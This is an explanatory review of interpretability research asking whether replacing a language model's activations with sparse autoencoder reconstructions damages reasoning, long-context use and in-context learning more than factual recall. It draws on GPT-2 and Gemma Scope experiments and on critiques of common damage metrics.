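# Whether reasoning, planning and in-context learning suffer most when a model's activations are replaced by sparse reconstructions

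## Sparse dictionaries, splicing and the claim to be tested

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Between input and prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, whose meaning is not obvious. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those numbers represent. One of its main tools since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Researchers also call an SAE a dictionary. Each direction, together with its strength on a given token, is called a latent or feature.

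Sparse reconstructions of a model's activations are imperfect, and a model that runs on them predicts text less well. It is unclear whether this damage affects all of the model's abilities equally or falls mainly on multi-step reasoning, the use of long texts, planning and in-context learning (doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights).

The answer affects what dictionaries can be used for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) hoped that their method was a step towards a complete list of a model's features, which could be used to guarantee that the model will not behave dangerously, for example by deceiving people. A list that covered grammar and common facts but left out the features used in reasoning would not support that guarantee. Most experiments on the question used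 small open models, far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their results may not hold for the systems that people most want to inspect.

### From the residual stream to a dictionary

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds the result of its computation back in. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token. At any boundary between two layers, the later layers receive only the residual streams of the tokens so far.

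In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the residual stream has 512 entries per token, and a single entry rarely corresponds to a single concept. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover those directions from the activations alone.

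The SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent strengths z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of directions, in which most weights are zero. The list z is usually much longer than x.

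To train the SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, collect its activations at one layer, and adjust the SAE to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the latent strengths to penalize the SAE for every latent it uses, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest latents on each token. This design, called TopK, directly fixes L0, the average number of latents active on a token. They trained their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

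Neither version of the objective includes the language model's predictions. Squared error rewards the SAE for matching whatever varies most in the activations, but a component that varies little may still strongly affect later layers. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case. In many models, a few enormous values, concentrated in a few dimensions and token positions, put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction accurately scores well almost regardless of how it reconstructs the rest. Their dictionaries for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that the model would still work with the reconstruction in place of the original activations, so researchers test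 that separately.

### Splicing, and analyses that keep the error

To test a dictionary by splicing, the experimenter runs a text through the model up to the layer the dictionary was trained on, passes each token's residual stream x through the SAE, and replaces x with the reconstruction x̂. The remaining layers then run as usual, but they receive only what the dictionary captured. The experimenter compares the resulting predictions with those of the original model.

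What splicing deletes is the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. Since x = x̂ + e, adding e back restores the original activation exactly. Many well-known uses of SAEs do add it back, and they answer a different question. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, studied how a model completes a sentence in which one person gives something to another. They recorded the latents on a variant of the sentence with a different name, and then edited the residual stream on the original sentence:

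x′ = x + Σ (new strength − old strength) × direction

The sum runs over the edited latents. The formula starts from x, so the reconstruction error stays in place. If the experimenter edits nothing, the model behaves exactly as before, however poor the dictionary. Such an edit can show that certain latents influence an answer, but not that the dictionary holds everything the model needs to produce one. The same limit applies to attribution graphs (diagrams of how features contribute to an output) when they include the error as an unexplained node.

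Splicing at one layer is also a mild version of the test. Following a computation through the model in terms of latents requires dictionaries at several layers, and their errors interact. *ReSAE* (2026) describes replacing four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once. When each layer's reconstruction came from the clean activation, the best dictionaries raised the model's loss from 2.260 to 2.398. Replacing the layers in sequence was harder because each later dictionary received activations that the earlier replacements had already altered.

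### Three measures of the damage

The simplest measure is delta loss, which is the language model's cross-entropy loss with the dictionary spliced in minus its loss without it. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Older papers often give perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Cunningham and colleagues spliced a dictionary into layer 2 of Pythia-70M and saw perplexity on the Pile, a large collection of text, rise from 25 to 40. That is a delta loss of 0.47 nats, a large increase for one layer of a very small model. Delisle and Tan, who call delta loss "splice cost", reduced it by up to 44% at the same sparsity in models where one direction dominates the activations. They removed that direction before training the dictionary and added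 it back to the reconstruction afterwards.

Many papers also report loss recovered, which compares the spliced model with one whose activation the experimenter has set to zero:

loss recovered = (zeroed loss − spliced loss) / (zeroed loss − original loss)

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test suite for dictionaries, includes this score, and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) still reports it alongside delta loss. The problem with the score is its baseline. One reply in a thread that the interpretability researcher Bushnaq started in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with plausible numbers. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2 nats, splicing raises it to 3, and zeroing the residual stream raises it to 13. Loss recovered is then (13 − 3) / (13 − 2), or about 91%.

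Despite that score, the model's perplexity has risen from 7.4 to 20. The score is high only because zeroing the residual stream wipes out everything the model has computed up to that layer. Uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the zeroed model, at 13 nats, does worse than one with no knowledge of language. Almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Some researchers prefer to replace the stream with its average value, which does less harm and is therefore a stricter baseline.

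Gao and colleagues proposed a third measure, based on training compute. Loss falls fairly regularly as training compute increases, so one can estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the spliced model's loss. With the 16-million-latent dictionary in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% when measured against zero ablation.

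Compute equivalence gives a better sense of scale, but it is hard to calculate. It requires a reliable curve relating loss to compute for the model family, and few people outside the large laboratories have one. Bushnaq extrapolated from published curves and guessed that most dictionaries leave a model with between a hundredth and a tenth of its effective compute, or less. A guess was necessary because most papers did not report enough for a proper conversion. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens in all their experiments, so their GPT-4 figure could hardly reflect damage to the use of long texts.

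### What an average over tokens can hide

All of these measures begin with a loss averaged over tokens, and very different patterns of damage can produce the same average. A delta loss of 0.05 nats could come from a rise of 0.05 on every token, which lowers the probability of each correct token by about 5%. It could also come from no change on 99 tokens out of 100 and a rise of 5 nats on the hundredth, which divides that token's probability by almost 150. A model that always writes its most probable token will seldom change its output in the first case, but in the second it will usually go wrong at the hundredth token. If that token determines how a problem gets solved, whatever follows may be wrong too.

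Bushnaq's argument rests on a similar idea. A model avoids most of its loss through fairly easy predictions, and a strong model improves on a mediocre one by only a small amount in nats. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is therefore much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, though delta loss is the same. Bushnaq argued that a dictionary could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a nat. A later reply in the thread extends the point to scale, suggesting that if 95% of GPT-4's circuits were destroyed, the remaining 5% might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right. On this view, delta loss becomes less informative as models become more capable. The argument shows that concentrated damage could go unnoticed, but it includes no measurement showing that the damage is in fact concentrated.

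Work outside the SAE literature supports this possibility, because difficult tasks do seem to depend on a minority of tokens. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B, write solutions to mathematics problems and measured how far a larger reasoning model disagreed with it at each token. The two models disagreed markedly on about 8% of the tokens, mostly near the start of a solution. Planning words made up 1.9% of all tokens but 14% of the 1% with the most disagreement. Letting the larger model choose the tokens at these few positions, while the small model wrote the rest, recovered most of the larger model's performance.

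*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports a 2024 result by Fang and colleagues that points the same way. They classed 9% of the tokens in natural text as "key". Perplexity on those tokens correlated strongly with performance on downstream tasks (about −0.96), while perplexity on the other 91% had almost no relation to it. Neither team spliced in a dictionary, so it is still unknown whether reconstruction errors do their harm at these tokens or elsewhere.

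In at least one clear case, an average concealed a rare failure in the dictionaries themselves. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire, of the interpretability company Goodfire, trained SAEs on the small model Gemma-2-2b and stored part of the training state at low precision to save memory. The resulting dictionaries were indistinguishable from full-precision ones on 113 standard classification tasks, but their reconstruction error was 23 times higher on the first tokens of sequences, where activations are unusually large. Such tokens make up a fraction of a percent of the text. They have no special connection to reasoning, and the training deliberately excluded them, so the case is little more than a warning about averages.

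The obvious remedy is to test the spliced model on tasks. A participant in Bushnaq's thread asked whether anyone had done so, and suggested that even drops on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, would be informative if broken down by category. The reply was that a little such work existed, but much less than the subject deserved. Researchers have since published benchmark drops for Google's Gemma 2 models, but such tests have not become routine. None of the eight metrics SAEBench uses to score dictionaries measures a spliced model's accuracy on reasoning problems. Karvonen and colleagues regard the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as a necessary but insufficient test, because they found that gains on it do not reliably bring gains in practical use.

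### The claim, and a measure for it

Comparing damage across tasks requires a common scale. Raw accuracy will not do, because a model that guesses on a four-option test still gets 25%, while one that guesses at the answer to an arithmetic problem gets close to nothing. Retained capability, R, corrects for this:

R = (spliced accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

R is 1 when splicing does no harm on the task and 0 when it reduces the model to guessing. Suppose splicing lowers a model's accuracy from 65% to 55% on a four-option knowledge test, and from 40% to 30% on arithmetic problems with free answers. The plain ratios of accuracy are 0.85 and 0.75, which makes arithmetic look more affected. But R is 0.75 on both, because the model has lost a quarter of its above-chance accuracy in each case.

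The claim to be tested is that, for a given model with given dictionaries at given layers, splicing leaves a lower R on tasks that depend on multi-step reasoning, long context, in-context learning or planning than on tasks that depend on recalled facts, common sense or familiar patterns of language. If the damage is instead evenly spread, R should be about the same on every task, apart from sampling noise.

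The claim is about differences in R between tasks, regardless of its overall level. A model with an R of 0.9 on factual questions and 0.4 on multi-step arithmetic would show damage concentrated in arithmetic. A model with an R of 0.5 on both would have a lower average R, but it would count against the claim because R is the same on both tasks.

When the original model barely beats chance, R's denominator is tiny and R is mostly noise. A model that scores 28% on a four-option test, for example, is only three percentage points above chance. This is an obstacle with small models, many of which are poor at multi-step reasoning even before their activations are replaced. R is also hard to apply to planning, which is seldom scored by accuracy, so evidence about planning has to come from less direct methods.

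A low R can have several causes. Dictionaries are trained on particular collections of text, often in short passages, so a test made up of long documents or worked mathematics may differ from that text in ways unrelated to the ability under test, a problem called distribution shift. Long tasks also give small errors more chances to spoil the final answer, so damage that is even across tokens could still produce a lower R on multi-step problems. In that case, the claim would hold for task performance but not for damage per token. A dictionary's users would need to know whether the cause is small errors on every token or a missing set of features, because the two need different repairs.

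## GPT-2 small on texts longer than its dictionaries were trained on

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders, 2024) was an early test of whether splicing damages a model's use of long texts. It used GPT-2 small, which reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and dictionaries that Anders's collaborator Joseph Bloom had trained on 128-token passages. Splicing in the dictionaries did far more damage beyond 128 tokens than within that length. Much of the damage probably came from the way GPT-2 represents a token's position, so it is weak evidence about long context itself.

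### A disagreement over the same dictionaries

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) released 12 dictionaries, one for the residual stream entering each layer. The first, at layer 0, reconstructs activations before any layer has acted on them. Each dictionary has 24,576 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The average number of latents active per token (L0) rose from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9.

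By Bloom's figures, splicing in the dictionaries one at a time did little harm. It raised the model's loss from about 3.3 nats to between 3.32 at layer 0 and 3.57 at layer 11. One reader thought the largest increase was substantial, since a similar gap in loss separates the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Another replied that the comparison was loose because the two model families use different test texts and tokenizers.

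Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, raised a more serious objection. He ran his own evaluation code on the dictionaries and got a much higher spliced loss at layer 1. Switching to OpenWebText did not remove the discrepancy. Logan Riggs eventually traced it to passage length, since Bloom had measured the loss on passages of 128 tokens and Marks had used passages of any length. When Marks limited his passages to 128 tokens, he reproduced Bloom's results.

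Marks thought both numbers were worth reporting because the dictionaries did well at the task they were trained for, but anyone who used them on ordinary text would soon have problems. He also noticed that one of his own dictionaries, for Pythia-70M, kept working on longer passages, although he had also trained it on sequences of at most 128 tokens.

### What happened past position 128

Anders ran 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText through GPT-2 small in contexts of 1,024 tokens, spliced in one dictionary at a time, and recorded L0, reconstruction error and delta loss at each position.

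All three followed reasonable trends up to position 128 and rose steeply at later positions. Extra latents normally improve a reconstruction, but past position 128 the dictionaries used more latents (a higher L0) and reconstructed the activations less well. This suggests that many of the extra latents activated when they should not have.

The breakdown was more abrupt at some layers than at others. The layer 0 dictionary was reliable only up to its training length, while those for the last layers stayed reliable until about position 200. At late positions, the damage was worst in roughly layers 1 to 4 and mildest near the end of the model. Within the first 128 tokens, late layers were instead damaged more than early ones. Anders suggested that this was because all the dictionaries were the same size, while later layers may contain more features to capture.

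Anders found that activations were very slightly smaller at late positions than at early ones. Squared error grows with the size of the vector being reconstructed, so activation size does not explain the failure at late positions.

He also tested how dictionaries affect one another, using only the first 100 tokens. Splicing in a dictionary at an early layer tended to raise the reconstruction error of dictionaries at later layers, and most such replacements also raised their L0. The layer 9 dictionary did badly whichever earlier layer he replaced. The long-context results come from splicing one layer at a time, so they may understate the effect of replacing several layers at once.

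### Two reading tests with opposite patterns

After measuring loss, Anders measured accuracy on 1,000 questions from each of two reading tests. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a short passage. In the Children's Book Test, it is given 20 sentences of a story and has to predict a word missing from the next sentence. Anders used only the questions in which the missing word is a common noun.

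| | LAMBADA | Children's Book Test |
|---|---|---|
| Length compared with 128 tokens | Mostly shorter | Longer |
| Accuracy of original model | 26.6% | 41.9% |
| Early layer spliced | Little change | About 0% for the earliest layers |
| Late layer spliced | Clearly lower | About two thirds of original accuracy |

An accuracy of about 0% on the Children's Book Test implies that guessing scores almost nothing, so retained capability R is the ratio of the two accuracies. R is close to 0 at early layers and about 0.67 at late ones. On LAMBADA, R at early layers must be fairly close to 1. The same early-layer dictionaries therefore barely affected performance on LAMBADA but eliminated nearly all of it on the Children's Book Test. At face value, the damage is concentrated in long-context tasks.

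The usual measures, reconstruction error and delta loss, also poorly predicted which LAMBADA answers splicing would change. Anders sorted the questions into four groups by whether the original model and the spliced model had each answered correctly, and both measures were distributed in roughly the same way in all four. The spliced model sometimes got a question right that the original had missed, even though the right word had become less probable, presumably because competing words had lost more probability.

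The LAMBADA questions that suffered also varied from layer to layer. The errors looked almost random, raising the probability of the right word at one layer and lowering it at another. If the dictionaries consistently lacked features that certain questions require, those questions would probably suffer at many layers. This is only weak evidence against such a gap, because it comes from one type of question and a model that gets nearly three quarters of them wrong. On the Children's Book Test, Anders saw hints of a more consistent pattern across layers but did not pursue them.

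### Why the long test was a different kind of test

Distribution shift could explain much of the collapse, because the Children's Book Test prompts differ from the dictionaries' training text. They run past position 128 and are children's fiction instead of web pages. At roughly layers 2 to 5, a group of prompts also had very large activations, and splicing made the right answer far less likely on them. Anders could not tell whether activations that large were rare in the training text.

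Even the OpenWebText experiment, which kept the kind of text constant, leaves two explanations open. Activations late in a text may be hard to reconstruct because they contain information from hundreds of earlier tokens, which a small number of latents may be unable to represent. If so, a dictionary trained on long texts would also reconstruct them poorly. Alternatively, the problem may be that the dictionaries had no training examples from positions that late in a text, in which case training on longer texts should remove most of the damage.

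Anders's design cannot separate the effect of an unfamiliar position from the effect of more context, because position and context always increase together. The 600th token of a text, for example, has 599 tokens before it. All the dictionaries were trained on texts of the same length, so there was no dictionary trained on longer texts for comparison.

Layer 0 is an exception because no information has yet moved between tokens. Each activation there is just the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so splicing cannot delete information gathered from a long context. When the dictionary fails at this layer beyond position 128, on the same kind of text it was trained on, the position must be the cause.

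The results at the other layers are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Late layers were affected least. They should have been affected most if the main difficulty were the amount of information gathered from the context, since more of that information has reached them. The position vector fits this pattern better, because its contribution is largest at the start and shrinks relative to the rest as each layer adds its own output.

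### The position embeddings

Readers of the study suggested this explanation almost immediately. One asked whether the dictionaries were unable to represent GPT-2's position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. To test this, the reader proposed leaving the position embedding out of the reconstruction and adding it back by hand when splicing the reconstruction into the model.

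Anders agreed that position probably accounted for most of the failure at layer 0 but was less convinced about later layers. Activations at layer 0 are about ten times smaller than at any later layer, so the position embedding makes up only a small part of what the later dictionaries reconstruct. Another participant expected position to be part of the problem but not most of it, and suspected that the encoder can no longer tell real features from noise in unfamiliar input.

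The two ideas are compatible. A small unfamiliar component could disturb an encoder that has to pick a few dozen latents out of 24,576, especially if many of their directions overlap. Two researchers found this happening at layer 0 in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, a short research note from summer 2024. Layer 0 is convenient to study because every possible input is a token vector plus a position vector, so they could compute the whole set. They scored each latent by averaging its strength over all tokens at each position and taking the highest of those averages:

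positional score = max over positions (mean over tokens of latent strength)

Only about 50 latents scored highly. Most responded to a range of neighbouring positions, although the first few positions in a text had their own latents.

Beyond position 128, these latents activated as if the token were much earlier in the text. The dictionary had no directions for the new positions, so it could not reconstruct them. Latents for particular tokens also activated on the wrong ones. For example, one that normally responds to arrows such as "->" activated on the word fragment "leep". The reconstruction was significantly worse than a random vector of about the right size, which helps explain why splicing could reduce a model's accuracy to zero.

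The late position embeddings seem to be difficult to reconstruct because of their direction rather than their magnitude. Gibson (2025) found that their magnitude varies only moderately after the first 100 positions in GPT-2. Their direction does change, and a dictionary trained on 128-token passages has no examples of the later directions.

The problem may be largely confined to older models. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream. Most recent models, and the Pythia family, instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors inside attention. These add no position vectors to the residual stream, so a dictionary at layer 0 has no unfamiliar ones to reconstruct. This fits Marks's observation about Pythia-70M, although he had trained on sequences of varying length, padding the short ones on the left, and could not rule out that this had helped.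 One participant in the discussion thought the failure needed both learned position embeddings and short training texts.

### Do longer training texts close the gap?

The obvious test for GPT-2 is to train new dictionaries on 1,024-token passages and repeat the measurements. Anders hoped that longer training contexts would fix the problem, and according to the note on layer 0, a little further training on longer text might be enough. Neither source includes a test of this. Later work provides indirect evidence, mostly from models with rotary embeddings.

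Delisle and Tan evaluated a publicly released dictionary for layer 6 of Pythia-160M at three context lengths. They measured the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. Over all tokens, it rose from 0.024 with contexts of 128 tokens to 0.063 with 512 and 0.119 with 2,049. By this measure alone, reconstruction was about five times worse at the longest length than at the shortest.

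The dictionary's reconstruction of ordinary content did not deteriorate as contexts grew longer. Outside the single direction that massive activations dominate, the unexplained fraction fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.189 and then to 0.178. The dictionary reconstructed the dominant direction easily, but that direction's share of the variance fell from 88% in short contexts to 33% in the longest, so the harder part of the activations had more weight in the score.

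This is the best evidence here that GPT-2's collapse is not universal, but it has limits. The scores average over every position in a context, so they could hide a problem confined to the last few hundred tokens. The longest contexts were made by joining texts with separators, and an unrelated document may be of little use in processing the tokens after it. Delisle and Tan also did not splice the dictionary into the model at each length, and a constant reconstruction error could still do more harm late in a text if what the reconstruction missed mattered more there.

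*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains dictionaries on Pythia-160M with sequences of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens. Each latent has a learned coefficient that reflects how long its activity tends to persist across tokens. Sequence length made little difference to these coefficients. The median rose only from 0.122 to 0.151, a small change compared with the spread among latents at any one length. One might have expected a larger shift if short training texts hid many slow-changing features. But the comparison does not measure whether a model works better when its activations are replaced by reconstructions from a dictionary trained on longer sequences.

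Training lengths have grown only modestly from Bloom's 128 tokens. The main experiments in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* use 256 tokens, and *ScopeSAE* (October 2026) uses 512 for Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Both lengths are far shorter than the documents and conversations that current models handle, so distribution shift remains a problem for tests on long documents.

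Long context may also be difficult in itself. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in two language models, roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary. It increased steadily with position in the text but stayed nearly constant in artificial data with similar statistics but no change over time. Standard SAE training assumes that the number of features needed per token does not depend on position, so a dictionary may run short of latents late in a text. Bloom had similarly noticed that the number of active latents in GPT-2 sometimes increased over a prompt.

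Lubana and colleagues also split activations from Gemma-2-2B into a part that changes slowly over a text and a part that changes quickly. The latents of standard SAEs matched the fast part better than the slow part, with similarity scores of about 0.54 and 0.36. The researchers built an alternative that predicts each activation from earlier tokens, then uses sparse latents for what remains. Its predicted component matched the slow part with a score of 0.75.

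Despite such a mismatch, splicing may preserve slow-changing information, because a dictionary can reconstruct an activation accurately even when its latents divide up the information unhelpfully. The alternative method reconstructed activations about as well as the best standard SAE. Its normalised error was 0.139 against the SAE's 0.139 on web text, 0.139 against 0.152 on simple stories, and 0.152 against 0.149 on code. If standard dictionaries were losing much contextual information, a method with direct access to the earlier tokens should have had a larger advantage. However, these errors are averaged over positions, which could hide a difference late in the text.

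*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes dictionaries trained on the average activation over a stretch of text, such as one turn of a conversation, instead of on each token's activation. Averaging removes details that vary from word to word and keeps broad properties such as the topic. It also makes long conversations easier to analyse, because there is one list of latents per turn instead of one per token. But later layers take a separate activation for each token as input, and an average cannot replace these, so the dictionaries do not solve the splicing problem.

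The collapse in GPT-2 is therefore poor evidence that sparse reconstructions stop a model from using long texts. A smaller impairment may remain at positions the dictionaries were trained on, and detecting it requires measuring spliced loss at each position in a model with rotary embeddings, such as Gemma 2.

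## Gemma Scope: damage by position and by kind of text

Google DeepMind took this measurement in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the paper that accompanied its release of more than 400 open dictionaries for Gemma 2. The dictionaries cover every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Google DeepMind trained each one on 4 to 16 billion tokens, compared with 300 million for Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries. The text came from the same distribution as Gemma 1's training data.

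In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a component called the MLP then processes each token individually. Lieberum and colleagues trained separate dictionaries on the attention heads' outputs, the MLP's output and the residual stream after both. These dictionaries all use JumpReLU, a design that sets a latent to zero unless its strength exceeds a learned threshold. Unlike a TopK dictionary, a JumpReLU dictionary can use more latents on some tokens than on others.

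The evaluation used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and left out special tokens, such as the start-of-text token. Splicing in one dictionary usually does little damage. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a web page about a dictionary for the middle of the 2B model, lists a loss of 2.94 nats without the dictionary and 3.05 with it. That is a delta loss of 0.11 nats, although the dictionary explains only 75% of the variance in the activations.

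### Position within 1,024 tokens

Lieberum and colleagues measured reconstruction error at each position for dictionaries with about 131,000 latents in the middle layer of the 9B model. In the residual stream, error was close to zero at the start of a sequence, rose quickly over the first few tokens and then gradually levelled off. Error in the attention outputs was almost flat after 100 tokens. Error in the MLP output peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly. Other models, layers and dictionary sizes gave similar curves.

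The researchers suggested that attention contributes more when there is plenty of earlier text, while the MLP mostly handles local patterns such as short word sequences. On this account, activations that contain more information from the context are somewhat harder to reconstruct. Reconstruction error may understate this difficulty, because a JumpReLU dictionary can use more latents for harder activations.

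None of the curves has a sudden break like the one past position 128 in GPT-2. This is probably because these dictionaries were trained on sequences as long as the test sequences, although Lieberum and colleagues do not give the training length. Neuronpedia lists a context size of 1,024 tokens, but it also lists the Pile as the dataset, which is not the text used in training, so both entries may describe Neuronpedia's own processing. Gemma 2's rotary position embeddings may also have helped prevent a break.

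The easy early tokens affect how other results should be read. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study of what dictionaries fail to reconstruct, dropped the first 200 tokens of every 1,024-token context to keep position from influencing its results. A test on 128-token passages uses only tokens that study would have dropped, so it probably makes a dictionary look better than it would on longer text.

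Delta loss by position is a more direct test of the long-context claim than reconstruction error. Language models usually predict later tokens better because they have more context. If splicing took away that advantage, the spliced model's loss would fall less over the sequence than the original model's, so delta loss would rise with position.

Lieberum and colleagues found the delta loss measurements too noisy to show a clear effect of position. Damage seemed slightly lower on the first few tokens, especially in the residual stream. This would be unsurprising, since reconstruction is nearly perfect there, and it is weak evidence about tokens that depend on distant text.

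The noise comes partly from the small sample, since 2,048 sequences provide only 2,048 tokens at each position. If the effect of splicing on a single token had a standard deviation of 1 nat, the standard error at each position would be 1/√2048, or about 0.022 nats, which is a fifth of the delta loss in the Neuronpedia example. Averaging over blocks of 100 neighbouring positions could reduce the noise up to tenfold, which might be enough to reveal a gradual trend.

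These results make a general collapse on long texts unlikely within the lengths used in training, but a smaller effect is still possible. In ordinary text, few tokens depend on a detail from hundreds of tokens earlier, so a dictionary could delete such details while adding very little to the average loss at position 900. A stronger test would use passages in which the answer appears only near the beginning, and the passages would need to be longer than 1,024 tokens, which is only a few pages.

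### Low damage on mathematics, high damage on Europarl

Lieberum and colleagues also measured delta loss on separate parts of the Pile. Of the parts they tested, delta loss was lowest on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of computer-generated problems, and highest on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in 21 languages. The mathematics result seems at first to contradict the claim that reasoning suffers most.

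The researchers thought the mathematics result might reflect how formulaic the problems are. In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) generated the problems from templates based on a school curriculum for pupils up to age 16, with some additions. One example is "Calculate -841880142.544 + 411127." Others chain several steps, for instance by defining four functions in terms of one another and asking for the value of a combination.

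Formulaic text is not necessarily easy to predict, however. *The Pile* (2021), the paper that introduced the collection, reports the losses of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on each part, and DeepMind Mathematics had the highest loss per byte for every model tested. The largest GPT-3 model had a loss of 2.02 bits per byte there, compared with 0.72 for the collection as a whole. Random numbers in the questions are probably a large part of the reason, because each random digit carries about 3.3 bits of information and mathematical ability doesn't help a model predict it.

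Splicing can therefore do little harm on most of the text in these problems. Template words such as "Calculate" are easy to predict from context. The digits in a question are unpredictable, so a damaged model can predict them about as well as an intact one. Only the answer requires mathematics, and it is usually a small part of the text. Saxton and colleagues capped questions at 160 characters and answers at 30.

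Delta loss could be low even when splicing severely damages the answers. The answer to the addition problem above, -841469015.544, has 14 characters. Suppose each character is one token and the original model gives each correct character a probability of 0.98. Its chance of writing the whole answer correctly is 0.98¹⁴, or 75%. If splicing lowers the probability to 0.93 per character, that chance falls to 36%.

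That change adds only about 0.05 nats to the loss on each answer character. Averaged over the 48 characters of question and answer, and assuming no damage to the question, delta loss is about 0.015 nats, a small fraction of the 0.11 nats in the Neuronpedia example, even though the model's accuracy has halved. Saxton and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every character matched, which would have exposed the damage. Lieberum and colleagues did not score answers.

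Splicing also cannot remove an ability that the original model lacks, and many of these problems are probably too hard for a model with 2 or 9 billion parameters that has to answer without writing out any steps.

The mathematics result is therefore weak evidence against the claim. It does count against the cruder claim that dictionaries handle numbers and symbols badly in general, because that should have raised the loss throughout the problems. It does not show whether the spliced models could still do arithmetic, let alone multi-step arithmetic.

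The dictionaries did worst on Europarl, and Lieberum and colleagues suspected distribution shift, because the dictionaries were trained mostly on English text. Parliamentary speeches do not obviously demand more reasoning than other prose, so this damage probably has little to do with reasoning. An experiment that compared English trivia with reasoning problems in several languages could likewise find a lower R on the reasoning problems because of the difference in language.

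Some changes in the text have a smaller effect. Lieberum and colleagues also spliced dictionaries trained on the base 9B model into the version tuned to follow instructions. On 1,024 replies written by the tuned model, these dictionaries raised the loss almost as little as ones trained on the tuned model itself, though the two sets differed more in reconstruction error.

To explain this, the researchers suggested that tuning adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction. If they are right, a dictionary can miss a whole group of features while delta loss barely changes, which the claim about reasoning requires. But they did not identify any such features, and nothing suggests that features used in reasoning were among them.

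Splicing in the base model's dictionaries sometimes lowered the loss on the users' prompts. Lieberum and colleagues pointed out that tuning trains a model to write good replies but does not train it to predict what users will type. A change in loss on users' prompts, or on the random digits in a mathematics question, is a poor guide to what the model can still do.

### Attention outputs and the residual stream

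Long-context tasks and in-context learning both rely on attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. If dictionaries damaged attention outputs more than other activations, they might reduce performance on these tasks more than on factual recall. Results from two sets of dictionaries appear to conflict on whether attention outputs are damaged more.

In Gemma Scope, splicing did more harm in the residual stream than in the attention or MLP outputs, although the fraction of variance left unexplained was similar at all three sites. Lieberum and colleagues pointed out that a single attention or MLP output is a small addition to the residual stream, so even a large error in it is a small error in the total.

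He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different order of damage in two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Replacing attention outputs recovered less of the model's performance than replacing the MLP output or residual stream. Yet in the 4B model, the dictionaries explained much of the variance in attention outputs, but noticeably less in the MLP outputs of the middle layers. They suggested that attention outputs depend more on relations between tokens, so errors in them do more harm.

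The two studies probably measured different things, so this probably doesn't support the claim. Lieberum et al. reported the rise in loss. He et al. call their measure "delta LM loss" but describe it as how much of the model's original performance can be recovered. If they scaled it against a model with the activation removed, as the "loss recovered" metric does, the baseline would be very different at each site.

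This could reverse the order. In the Neuronpedia example, splicing the residual stream raises loss by 0.11 nats and ablating it raises loss by 9.5, so loss recovered is about 99%. If splicing one attention output raised loss by only 0.02 nats, but ablating it raised loss by just 0.1 because the rest of the model can largely do without it, loss recovered would be 80%. The attention dictionary would score worse despite adding less than a fifth as much loss.

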